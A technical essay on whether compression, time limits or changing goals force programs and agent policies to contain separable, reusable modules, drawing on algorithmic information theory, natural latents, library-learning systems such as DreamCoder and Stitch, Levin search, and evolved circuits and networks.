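If x and y each determine Λ′, then Λ′ consists of information that they share. Given Λ, they share only I(x:y|Λ) bits, so Λ′ can add at most that many bits to what Λ already contains. Redundancy makes the first two terms on the right small, and mediation makes the third small. If each term is at most 100 bits, converting Λ to Λ′ takes at most about 300 bits, or 6% of a 5,000-bit table.

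Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove the same result for random variables in *Natural Latents*. There, Λ must be a function of each variable, and the variables must be independent given Λ. Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Two distant regions have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the details of one region carry no information about the other.

They also prove a converse. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y but explain the correlation with different mediators. Alice can be certain that her mediator is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, only if hers is a natural latent. This is because X alone is always a mediator, and so is Y. Bob might use either, so Alice's mediator has to be a function of X alone and also a function of Y alone.

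### Existence

None of this shows that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell write of the string version that "there's no guarantee that any natural latent exists at all", and the point and the line have none. A reviewer of their post wanted a rigorous example and guessed that running a complex program on several random inputs would give one, with the program as a natural latent of the outputs.

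The guess is right for a program that prints t followed by its input, as in the example of the ten tasks, but it is wrong in general. Suppose a program stores the slope a and intercept b of a random line over a field with 2^n elements, and turns an input c into the point (c, ac + b). The line is a mediator for the resulting points, but each point provides only n of the line's 2n bits, so redundancy fails by n bits. No other string does better. Two random points on a random line are unrelated, so only very simple strings are common to both, and such strings cannot explain the total saving of 6n − 5n = n bits for three points. The construction works only if the whole program can be recovered from every output.

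### Slightly different tables

In practice, ten tasks might need slightly different versions of the table. If they all change the same 50 bits, the other 4,950 bits are still a natural latent, and the changed bits become part of the private remainders.

If each task instead flips its own random 1% of the bits, the original table t still satisfies mediation, because the flips in one task are unrelated to those in another. A majority vote over the ten versions almost certainly recovers t, so t also contains nothing superfluous. But redundancy fails, because each solution contains a version of the table with about 50 wrong bits, and correcting them takes about 404 bits, or 8% of the table. Choosing a different Λ that each solution determines exactly does not fix this, because only constants always match across independently altered versions, as with noisy copies of a single bit.

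Mediation fails instead if some of the tasks share something extra. Suppose the tables are identical again, but five of the ten tasks also use a second random table u of 500 bits. The errors, in bits, are as follows:

| Change to the tasks | Λ | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | t | 0 | 0 |
| each task flips 1% of t | t | 0 | 404 in every task |
| each task flips 1% of t | empty | 40,960 | 0 |
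| five tasks also use u | t | 2,000 | 0 |
| five tasks also use u | t and u | 0 | 500 in the other five tasks |

In all these cases, a program of nearly minimal length can be modular. It stores t once, adds 404 bits of corrections per task if necessary, and stores u once for the five tasks that need it. An exact natural latent over all the tasks is therefore too strict a test for shared modules. In the last case, t is a natural latent for five of the tasks, and t and u together are a natural latent for the other five. Wentworth and Lorell expect such partial and nested arrangements. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains a related framework by Sam Eisenstat, which scores ways of organising the information that many variables share.

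### How small both errors can be

*Approximate Natural Latents have Exact Prices*, a post from 2026, works out how closely one variable can meet both conditions. Its example is a room with cameras in opposite corners, whose feeds are X and Y. The mediation error m is I(X;Y|Λ), the agreement between the feeds that Λ leaves unexplained. The redundancy error for X is I(Λ;Y|X), the information that Y would add about Λ for someone who has already seen X, and the error for Y is the reverse. These are the three quantities that Matveev and Romashchenko add up in their definition of entanglement. By the chain rule, they satisfy an identity for any distribution:

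I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + m

If m is zero, I(X,Y;Λ) is at least Wyner's common information, so the two redundancy errors add up to at least that quantity minus the mutual information. For a bit that noise flips with probability 0.1, the difference is 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each variable, the same overhead as in the earlier communication problem.

Allowing some mediation error requires the smallest possible value of I(X,Y;Λ) for each m. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found a formula for Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. With it, the identity shows that the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

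½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 + α)), where α = √(1 − 2^(−2m))

Here α is the correlation of two Gaussian variables that share m bits. An explicit Gaussian Λ reaches this minimum with equal errors for X and Y. Some values, in bits:

| Correlation | Shared information | Redundancy error when m = 0 | Smallest value at which all errors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.424 | 0.159 |
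| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 | 0.205 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error of a full mediator approaches half a bit, but it is zero when the variables are identical. The post includes a check of this odd jump, in which Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. The bias explains everything their results have in common. Yet adding Bob's rolls to Alice's would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information about it however often she has already rolled.

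Half a bit is small compared with the shared information, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. But the errors add up over a long solution. A thousand independent pairs with a correlation of 0.99 share 2,826 bits, and for any full mediator the redundancy error is at least 496 bits for one of the two solutions. Allowing even a small mediation error can reduce the redundancy error considerably, and at a correlation of 0.8, a mediation error of 0.05 bits reduces it from 0.42 to 0.26 bits.

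Sula and Gastpar also solved the case in which X and Y have many features with different correlations. For a given total mediation error, the shortest Λ leaves the same remaining correlation in every strongly correlated feature and omits the weakly correlated ones. *Introduction*, the opening post of the same series on Gaussian latents, predicts from this that as two observers' views diverge, the concepts they share will lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring.

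The actions in a policy are usually discrete, so the identity still applies but the Gaussian numbers do not. Using the identity requires the smallest I(X,Y;Λ) for each m. According to *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020), explicit formulas for this minimum were unknown for most distributions, and even the flipped bit had only a bound and a conjecture.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

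Mutual information has a concrete meaning even for strings with no common part. Suppose Alice holds x, Bob holds y, and an eavesdropper reads every message they exchange. They want to agree on a secret key, a string that is incompressible even given all the messages. Romashchenko and Zimand proved that the longest key they can reliably agree on has I(x:y) bits, up to a logarithmic term. Alice and Bob may toss coins, and they must know K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) in advance because they cannot compute them.

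Suppose Alice holds a line with slope a and intercept b, and Bob holds a point (c, d) on it. Alice sends a, and Bob computes b = d − ac. They use b as the key. An eavesdropper sees only a, which gives no information about b. For example, in the five-element field, if the line has slope 2 and intercept 1 and the point is (3, 2), Bob receives 2 and computes 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which equals 1 modulo 5.

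The method for arbitrary strings needs no geometry. Alice sends Bob a fingerprint of x, a kind of checksum, that is about K(x|y) bits long. Bob searches the strings that are simple enough given y until he finds one with that fingerprint, which is almost certainly x. This search may take an extremely long time. Both then compute a second fingerprint of x, with K(x) − K(x|y) = I(x:y) bits, and use it as the key.

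No method gives a longer key, because Alice and Bob cannot increase the information their strings share by exchanging messages. Someone who held both strings could increase it, for example by announcing the bitwise sum of two unrelated strings, but each message from Alice or Bob can depend only on the sender's string, the sender's coin tosses and the earlier messages.

The number of bits they must send depends on how the strings are related. Two people who hold different solutions from the example of the ten tasks can use t as a 5,000-bit key without exchanging any messages. For the point and the line, a key of n bits takes about n bits of messages. Gürpınar and Romashchenko (2020), in *Communication Complexity of the Secret Key Agreement in Algorithmic Information Theory*, proved that with slightly fewer than n bits of messages, the longest possible key shrinks to O(log n) bits. For other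 pairs with the same complexities, such as strings that differ in a suitable number of positions, a key of k bits takes a number of message bits proportional to k.

The choice of field matters again when Alice and Bob send the same number of bits. Romashchenko showed that if each sends n/2 bits, they can agree on a key of n/2 bits when the field has a subfield of the right size. If the field's size is prime, the key must be shorter than about 3n/7 bits. For n = 1,000, the limits are 500 and about 429 bits, respectively.

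The key is not a module that the two solutions have in common. It depends on which message is sent. If Bob sends c instead, Alice computes d = ac + b and the key is d. Bob also cannot compute b from his point until Alice has sent him a. The message and the key together are a and b, the complete line, so a program that stored both would store one entire solution. The code for one task also has nobody holding the other solution to send it a message, as Bob does.

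With three tasks, the longest key can be shorter than the total saving. Romashchenko and Zimand consider three people who each hold one of three random points on a line. The total saving is n bits, but the longest key has only 0.5n. In effect, each person must broadcast 1.5n bits so that everyone can reconstruct all three points. The points contain 5n bits together, so this leaves 5n − 4.5n = 0.5n bits secret.

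### What would force a shared module

When a shortest program for two solutions x and y consists of a shared part w and private code for each task, w is a mediator. By the inequality behind the uniqueness theorem, a short program can then compute any common part of x and y from w. Nothing else has to be in w, because one shortest program stores all of x in the shared part and another stores all of y. A string that every shared part contains must therefore be computable from x and from y, which makes it a common part. For the ten tasks, the whole table is such a string, but the point and the line have no substantial one.

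Having more tasks strengthens the conclusion. If the shared part is missing δ bits of the table, each of the ten pieces of private code must contain those bits, although one shared copy would have been enough. The program is then at least 9δ bits longer than the minimum, ignoring logarithmic terms. So if a program is within 900 bits of the minimum, its shared part can be missing at most 100 bits of the table. With a hundred tasks, the limit would be about nine bits.

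Material must therefore be in the shared part if it can be recovered from each task's solution separately, it is long compared with the error terms, and the policy is close enough to the shortest possible. A large table of facts could meet these conditions. A planner is less likely to, because it may not be possible to tell from the moves which planner chose them. If the planner is only 300 bits long, it can also be computed from any string with about 300 extra bits, so the inequality no longer implies anything about where the planner is.

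Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only that some short program can extract the material from the shared part, and running that program may take an enormous amount of computation. The material may be mixed with other content there and have no interface of its own. The argument also assumes that the program is already divided into a shared part and private code, but the shortest program for a set of tasks need not be divided this way.

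## Why the shortest program need not be modular

Dividing a program into parts takes extra bits. The program has to mark where a module begins and ends, and whenever it uses the module it has to name it, pass it inputs and read its output. If the module has m bits, marking it off takes d bits and each call takes c bits, then a program that uses it r times spends

m + d + rc

bits on it. Copying the module's code to every place that needs it would take rm bits. There is also a third option, a fused program, which has no general module and exploits the particular uses. Suppose one task needs the largest number in a list and another needs the smallest. A modular program could call one general routine twice, with a different comparison each time. A fused program could go through the list once and keep track of both numbers.

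Fused code can still have separable functions. If someone deletes the line that tracks the smallest number, the loop still finds the largest. But the program has no general routine that one could extract and use for something else.

### Breaking even

A module takes fewer bits than repeated copies once the number of uses, r, is greater than (m + d)/(m − c). If m is 200 bits, d is 30 and c is 20, two uses are enough, because the modular version takes 270 bits and the copies take 400. A 40-bit module with the same d and c needs at least four uses to save bits. A 20-bit module never saves any, because calling it takes as many bits as writing it out.

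Beating the copies does not make the modular version the shortest. At two uses, a fused program of 250 bits is shorter than either. With r uses a fused program has to stay below 230 + 20r bits, so the result depends on how much it grows with each new use. The last two columns of the table start from 250 bits and add 40 or 15 bits for every use after the second:

| Uses | Copies | Module | Fused, 40 bits per extra use | Fused, 15 bits per extra use |
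|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 270 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 | 600 | 290 | 290 | 265 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 330 | 370 | 295 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 630 | 970 | 520 |

The module gives the shorter program from the fourth use on if every new use needs a lot of special treatment, but never if the new uses fit easily into the existing code. More tasks therefore favour a module over copies, but not always over fused code.

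Fusing can save only a limited number of bits. Suppose that 12 of the 20 bits in each call specify an input that nothing else predicts, that the other 8 name the module and read its output, and that all these inputs and the module's 200 bits can be recovered from the solutions. Then, apart from error terms, any program for the solutions with r uses of the module has at least 200 + 12r bits, so the modular program is at most 30 + 8r bits longer than the shortest. At twenty uses, the modular program has 630 bits, and fusing can save at most 190 of them.

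When two programs are as close in length as 250 and 270 bits, which one is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language where marking off the module took 20 bits and each call took 5, the modular version would need only 230 bits for two uses. It would then be shorter than the fused version if the fused version still took 250.

### Any two halves are independent

Algorithmic independence does not distinguish a planner from other parts of a shortest program. Janzing and Schölkopf's criterion for separate mechanisms is that they share no algorithmic information, and almost any two parts of a shortest program meet this criterion.

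A shortest program need not be modular because it is itself incompressible. Let p be a shortest program for x, with a length of 4,000 bits. If a much shorter program q printed p, then putting a fixed instruction in front of q to run its output would give a program for x shorter than p, which is impossible. So K(p) is about 4,000 bits.

Now cut p into two halves, u and v. Each has a complexity of at most about 2,000 bits, because a program can simply contain it. Together they have a complexity of about 4,000 bits, because they determine p. Therefore

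I(u:v) = K(u) + K(v) − K(u,v) ≤ 2,000 + 2,000 − 4,000 = 0,

apart from logarithmic terms. This is a case of a general fact that *Two heads are better than two tapes* describes as easy: long pieces of an incompressible string are nearly incompressible even for someone who has the rest.

The argument applies wherever the text is cut. Cutting between the planner and the game code gives two independent parts, but so does cutting through the middle of the planner or separating the odd-numbered bits from the even-numbered ones. Any simple rule for dividing the text gives parts that pass the independence test, so the test cannot identify the planner.

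For longer programs, the test measures waste. If a program is s bits longer than the shortest one for the same output, any two parts of it share at most about s bits. The program with two copies of an incompressible 5,000-bit subroutine is about 5,000 bits too long, and the copies share about 5,000 bits. An ordinary interface also repeats some information, since the code on both sides must use the same function names and formats. A program close to the minimum length has little room even for this repetition, so its planner and game code must be nearly independent, but so must the two halves of its planner.

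### Modular and entangled programs with the same information

Suppose a policy has two shortest programs, one modular and one entangled. Each contains almost exactly the information in the policy's behaviour, and a short program can convert either into the other. The modular program therefore contains almost no additional information, such as how planning works in general.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* sketches a search that finds a given shortest program from its output. Let x be the output, and let L be its complexity. The search works as follows:

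1. Run all programs of length L in parallel.
2. Keep a list of those that print x, in the order in which they halt.
3. Return the i-th program on the list, where i is the position of the wanted program.

Besides x, the search needs only L and i. L takes about log L bits, and i also takes few bits because the list cannot be long. Suppose 2^k programs of length L print x. There are only 2^L programs of that length, so at most 2^(L−k) strings can each be printed by that many. We can describe x by its position among those strings, using L − k bits plus O(log L) bits to state L and k. No description of x is shorter than L bits, so k is O(log L), and i takes at most about k bits.

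The modular program can be turned into the entangled one by running it to get x and then searching for the other program. For programs of a few thousand bits, this conversion needs only a few dozen extra bits of information plus a constant. The two programs therefore share almost the same amount of information with any third string, such as the rules of chess, a textbook on planning or the solution to one task. No measure of the information in the whole program can distinguish the modular one from the entangled one.

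The same holds approximately for programs slightly longer than the shortest. By the chain rule, a program s bits longer than the minimum contains at most about s bits of information that its output does not already provide. If the modular program is 190 bits longer than the shortest, it contains at most 190 bits of such information, apart from error terms.

The search is only theoretical, since no computer could come close to running all programs of 4,000 bits. But it makes precise a remark in the same post that theories of minimum description length typically treat programs as black boxes. Finding a program's parts requires looking at how it runs.

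### Scrambled programs

Scrambling a modular program seems to prove that short programs can be entangled. The scrambling replaces the text of a 4,000-bit program with 4,000 new bits, each recording whether its own selection of about half the original bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. With suitable selections, a fixed decoder can recover the original text and run it. The decoder adds a constant number of bits, plus a few to state the length of the text, so scrambling makes a long program only slightly longer.

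The scrambled text has no separate parts in any useful sense. Changing one bit of it changes about half of the decoded program, so nobody can edit the chess code without ruining the rest. If the original text is nearly incompressible, one can also choose the selections so that neither half of the scrambled text gives much information about either half of the original.

However, this kind of scrambling only hides the parts, because the decoder restores the original text in memory when the program runs. The decoded copy has the same planner and game code, with the same narrow interface, and deleting its chess code leaves Connect Four intact.

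A more thorough version could scramble its working memory again after every step. A snapshot taken between two steps would then show no separate world model or plan. But each step still has to decode the values it works on using a fixed rule, and applying that rule to any snapshot makes it readable. In a mild case of such scrambling, two quantities are spread over the same two neurons, and a rotation separates them.

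Any shortest program that has a modular equivalent of the same length also has a short recipe for recovering a modular program, which is to search through all programs. We therefore can't define real entanglement as the absence of a short recipe. Scrambling is different because its recipe is also fast, and the program carries it out on every run. A stricter definition would call a program entangled only if no simple and fast recoding of its text or memory reveals separate parts. Scrambled programs don't meet this definition, and neither does Flint's planner, which stores no world model but still has separate routines for modelling and planning.

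### Libraries found by compression

The best evidence for the compression argument comes from systems that compress a set of programs and do find reusable parts. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to solve problems by writing short programs. It repeats three phases:

1. In the waking phase, it searches for a program that solves each task, using the functions in its current library.
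2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for code they have in common, and adds a function to the library if this reduces the total length of the library and the rewritten solutions.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network on past solutions and on random programs built from the library, so that the network can guide the next search.

The second phase applies the break-even calculation. Rewriting matters because similar solutions may not look alike at first. In one case the system had a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Among about 10^14 ways to rewrite them, it found a form of each that contained map, the standard function that applies an operation to every element of a list.

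DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions from 109 training tasks on lists, and many of these functions call earlier ones. It first learned a function that filters a list, then used it in one that finds the largest element, and used that in one that finds the n-th largest. It could then sort a list with five function calls by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The same program has 32 calls when written only with the functions DreamCoder started from, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

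The functions also helped with new tasks. Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a competition before training and 79.6% after training on other problems. The neural network contributed to this improvement, but so did the library, since the full system solved more unseen tasks than versions that couldn't form new functions and versions that stored whole solutions for reuse without compressing them.

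*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much faster method called Stitch. It starts from an empty template, fills in one piece at a time, and drops a template once it can show that no completion would beat the best function found so far. In the paper's experiments, every symbol counts as 100 units and every application of a function to an argument counts as 1.

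One of their examples has three short programs that each contain an expression of the form 3 + α × β, with different values for α and β. The fixed part of the expression takes 304 units (m), the placeholders for the two arguments add 200 to the definition (d), and each call takes 102 (c). Three copies of the fixed part take 912 units, while the function and three calls take 810, so the function is worth adding. With only two uses, the function and its calls would take 708 units, compared with 608 for two copies.

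Stitch was about 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and found libraries of similar quality. It was tested on eight sets of drawing programs, learning functions from one part of each set. These functions made the programs in the other part between 2.55 and 11.57 times smaller on average. Since they shortened programs they were not chosen for, they must capture some regularity of the domain.

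### More recent systems

Later work has applied the idea to ordinary software and to proofs. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose ways to rewrite collections of Python programs around a shared library. Their system, Librarian, keeps the proposal with the lowest description length among those that pass at least as many tests as the original code. On ten collections of solutions to programming contests, it reduced the description length by 47%. Each library had about ten functions, each called about five times on average.

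But 38% of the functions were used only once. By the break-even calculation, a function used once always makes a program longer, so pressure for short code cannot explain these. The language model may simply have written code the way programmers do. Librarian also measures description length by how predictable the code is to a language model, which favours familiar code over the most compact code. Kovačič and colleagues chose this measure partly because merely minimising size can produce bad code. Their example is Perl golf, a game in which programmers write the shortest Perl program they can for a task, and the results are famously incomprehensible.

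*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) presents GrowLibm, which learns functions for mathematical software. The paper notes that Stitch does not use equations between programs. For example, on its own it misses that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, because the 2 is in a different place. *VeriBase* (November 2026) extends library learning to theorems for verifying software. It also describes DreamProver, which uses a cycle like DreamCoder's to turn candidate lemmas into a library that carries over to new theorems.

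A system can also build a library without reusing it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined LEGO-Prover, in which a language model writes and stores lemmas, then retrieves them for later proofs. Of 189 successful proofs with GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and no lemma was copied word for word into more than one proof. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library. But each of its attempts cost about six times as much, and with equal budgets it solved 23.8%, compared with 23.1% for the simpler method. LEGO-Prover adds lemmas that seem likely to be useful and does not require them to shorten the whole collection of proofs. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against compression as a source of reusable parts, but it does show that storing parts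 separately is not enough to get reuse.

People seem to choose reusable parts that will help compress future work, rather than those that best compress past work. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people built a series of geometric patterns and could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later. In one of the two experiments, groups of four consecutive patterns shared a hidden component. The helpers people saved were more consistent with compressing future patterns than with compressing those already seen, and algorithms that compress only past solutions could not reproduce their choices. Choosing the shortest program for a fixed set of tasks takes no account of usefulness for future tasks, or of the ease of local revision that *What program structures enable efficient induction?* gives as an advantage of modular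 programs.

### Languages in which functions are cheap

These systems search within languages in which using functions adds little to a program's measured size. DreamCoder writes its programs in a typed lambda calculus, a language built around defining functions and applying them to arguments. In Stitch, a call to a function with two arguments adds 102 units besides the arguments themselves, only slightly more than a single plus sign. The function's name also adds the same amount however large the library grows, although telling apart a thousand equally common functions takes about ten bits each time. The standard formula that Hernandez Cano and colleagues use to score helpers leaves out the size that interfaces add. It multiplies the size of each helper by the number of programs in which it appears, so a helper of 20 elements in three programs counts as saving 60, with nothing subtracted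 for its definition or its calls.

The range of candidates is an even more important restriction. DreamCoder first solves each task separately, then rewrites the solutions within a few steps of evaluation and extracts functions from them. The result is always a shared library and a separate program for each task, so a fused program that solves several tasks at once is never a candidate. The experiments therefore show that shared functions are often shorter than copies, as the break-even calculation predicts, but they do not compare shared functions with the best fused program.

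Limiting the length of each function does not by itself force a program to be modular, because a short function can be an interpreter for another language. The rest of the program can then be one long argument to that function, with no divisions. The limit works only if it also covers arguments, or if the language cannot express an interpreter.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) explains that interpreters also limit how much the choice of language matters. Suppose a call takes 20 bits in one language and 5 in another, and an interpreter for the second takes 3,000 bits in the first. After 200 calls, the shorter calls have saved as many bits as the interpreter takes. A policy that calls its functions thousands of times can therefore use an interpreter to shorten those calls in any general-purpose language. If a policy calls its functions only a few dozen times, whether it has modules may depend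 on the language.

A neural network may have no compact way to call a shared subroutine. In an ordinary feedforward network, where signals pass through each layer once, every layer has its own weights. If two different layers need the same computation, the network usually needs two copies of it, each with its own weights. The success of library learning in lambda calculus is therefore weak evidence about what short descriptions would look like in such a network.

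### A circuit that evolved without modules

When nothing rewards separation, a design process can produce a working system that is hard to divide into parts. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to give one output for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It could use a 10 × 10 grid of cells, each able to perform a simple logical function and connect to its neighbours. It had no clock, even though the tones change about a hundred thousand times more slowly than a signal passes through a cell.

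A string of 1,800 bits specified each configuration. Thompson started with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip, and produced each new generation mainly by recombining and mutating the better ones. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit told the two tones apart without visible errors.

The final circuit had many feedback loops and no modular layout. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as possible at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

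These cells make it hard to find modules using the wiring diagram. Identifying a part's Markov blanket requires a complete list of the channels between the part and its surroundings, and the diagram left some of them out. Human engineers usually avoid this problem by dividing a system into parts and restricting how they interact, so that each part can be understood separately. The genetic algorithm did not depend on understanding the parts separately, and it could use any physical effect that improved the score.

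The circuit also depended on its place on the chip. When Thompson moved it to another region, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there. After 100 more generations, evolution had restored perfect performance in the new region.

Thompson found the lack of modularity unsurprising, because the way the strings encoded circuits did not favour modules. The experiment also did not select for short programs or for parts that several tasks could reuse, since every configuration took 1,800 bits and there was only one task.

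## Running time, changing tasks and wiring cost as sources of modules

If pressure for short programs does not force a policy to have modules, a limit on time might. Limiting the time spent searching for solutions is more promising than limiting the policy's running time, because a search that reuses earlier work can be much faster. A limit on running time alone is not enough, because it favours lookup tables, which can find an action in one step per observation.

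### Faster search from past solutions

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search procedure for any problem whose solutions a program can check. It sets a time limit T and lets every program p run for 2^(−ℓ(p)) · T steps, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. If no program prints a correct solution, it doubles T and starts again. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets enough time once T reaches about a billion. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the bound as

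T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

Here T_A(x) is the time a program A takes to solve problem x, and T_U(x) is the time the universal search takes. The factor 2^ℓ(A) does not grow with the size of the problem, but it doubles with each bit added to A. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite".

Past solutions can reduce this factor. If many of them contain the same routine, the searcher can give it a short name, and new programs that use it become shorter and get their turn sooner. Achille and Soatto turned this idea into a theorem. Let h be the sequence of steps that solves a new task, T(h) its length, and ℓ(h) the number of bits that the searcher needs to specify it. Finding h takes about 2^ℓ(h) · T(h) steps. After the searcher has learned from past data D, it takes 2^ℓ(h|D) · T(h) steps, so the logarithm of the speed-up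 is ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D). For the best possible compressor, this becomes

log speed-up = K(h) − K(h|D) = I(h:D)

Ten bits of shared information therefore make the search about a thousand times faster.

Even a short planner can be very valuable by this measure. A 300-bit planner adds little to the total saving across a few tasks, but in a language without built-in tree search, a searcher that already has the planner avoids a factor of 2^300 in search time. Achille and Soatto also show that if past and new solutions come independently from one source q, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q), so there is little to learn from a simple source.

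The speed-up depends on how much information the solutions share, whether or not they have a common part. Suppose the past solution is a line over a field with 2^20 elements and the new one is a random point on it. Knowing the line reduces the search from 2^40 points (about a trillion) to 2^20 (about a million), which makes it 2^20 times faster, although the point and the line have no common part. The strings rs and rt, where r, s and t are 20 bits each, allow exactly the same speed-up and have r as a common part.

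Achille and Soatto point out that a system with unlimited time can solve every checkable task by brute force without learning anything. A system that has to be fast must learn at least I(h:D) bits from past data. Reusable subroutines are one way to store those bits, but the theorem does not require them.

### An early system that reused its solutions

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, solves a series of tasks with a version of Levin's search. When a program solves a task, OOPS freezes it in memory, where later programs can call it or make an edited copy. On each new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and the other half on programs written from scratch. If the earlier work doesn't help, OOPS wastes only about half its time.

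OOPS first learned to print k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. OOPS used its earlier solution to find opening code that changed the probabilities of later instructions, which made the search 1,000 times faster. By the speed-up theorem, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to about ten bits.

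The experiment shows that reuse can save a great deal of time. But Schmidhuber designed OOPS to keep its earlier programs as separate blocks, so the experiment cannot show that time pressure creates separate parts.

### Whether the fastest agents separate modelling from planning

Flint asked whether the most computationally efficient version of the planner without a stored world model would have to separate modelling from planning. The question is still open. Storing a model saves the time needed to find it again, which is a reason to expect fast agents to store models.

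However, the fastest way to do two jobs is sometimes to mix them. Finding the largest of 100 numbers takes 99 comparisons, and finding the smallest separately takes another 99, or 198 in all. A combined routine first compares the numbers in 50 pairs. It then finds the largest among the larger numbers from each pair and the smallest among the smaller ones. This takes 50 + 49 + 49 = 148 comparisons, the fewest that can guarantee the answer. Answering yes to Flint's question would require showing that modelling and planning offer no savings of this kind.

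### Shared information under a time limit

The speed-up theorem gives I(h:D) as an upper bound, which a searcher can reach only if it can extract all the information the data contain about the solution, however long that takes. To include time, let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The usual proof of the chain rule does not work for K^t, because it relies on an exhaustive search that may take far more than t steps.

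The chain rule does fail under a time limit if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. Let x be a random string of 1,000 bits and let y be f(x), where f is a one-way function that never gives the same output for two inputs. Each string determines the other, so without a time limit they share 1,000 bits. Now suppose that t is 2^40 steps, which is enough to compute f, and that no attack can recover x from y in fewer than 2^200 steps. Then K^t(x|y) must be at least about 160 bits, because otherwise an attacker could recover x by running every shorter program for 2^40 steps. Ignoring small terms:

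K^t(x,y) ≈ 1,000

K^t(y) + K^t(x|y) ≥ 1,000 + 160 = 1,160

Mutual information then has no single value. Knowing x saves about 1,000 bits in describing y, but knowing y saves at most about 840 bits in describing x.

In the 1990s Luc Longpré, working with Sarah Mocas and with Osamu Watanabe, proved that if the chain rule holds under time limits, one-way functions do not exist. In *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (2023), Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues considered a version of K^t in which programs can read a shared random string. They proved that, for this version, one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random process produces pairs of strings for which the chain rule often fails. For programs that make their own random choices, they could prove the equivalence only with looser time limits. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov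 Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proved it without loosening the limits.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If they exist, the order in which a policy learns its tasks can matter. Suppose the correct answers to task A are the bits of x and those to task B are the bits of y. A policy that has the solution to task A can quickly compute the solution to task B, but one that has only the solution to task B still lacks at least 160 bits of the solution to task A.

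A time limit can also hide a part that a program has. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 1,000-bit seed into 2,000 bits, and each half is the solution to one task. A program can store the seed once and use it for both tasks. But no fast program that sees only the two solutions can distinguish them from unrelated random strings. Both examples come from cryptography, and the theorems do not show how often solutions to ordinary tasks are related in this way.

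### Goals that change

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing tasks could produce modules. They evolved small neural networks whose input was a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns counted as objects, and one could appear in the left half, the right half or both. When the goal was always to detect whether both halves contained an object, the networks that evolved were not modular.

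In other runs, Kashtan and Alon switched the goal every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right". They reported that these networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only the final part had to change when the goal did. Such goals are called modularly varying, because the subproblems stay the same while their combination changes. They also reported an experiment with logic circuits that supported the same hypothesis. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies a simpler model with an exact solution to explain why modules emerge so quickly under modularly varying goals.

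The result has been hard to reproduce. One later attempt at the neural-network experiment produced tangled networks with both fixed and alternating goals, across many mutation rates, selection rules and population sizes. It was not an exact replication, and its simpler rules for choosing parents may explain why its result differed from Kashtan and Alon's. The tangled networks may also have arisen because switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours any network that needs few changes to switch, whether or not it is modular. Drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subproblems would remove this advantage.

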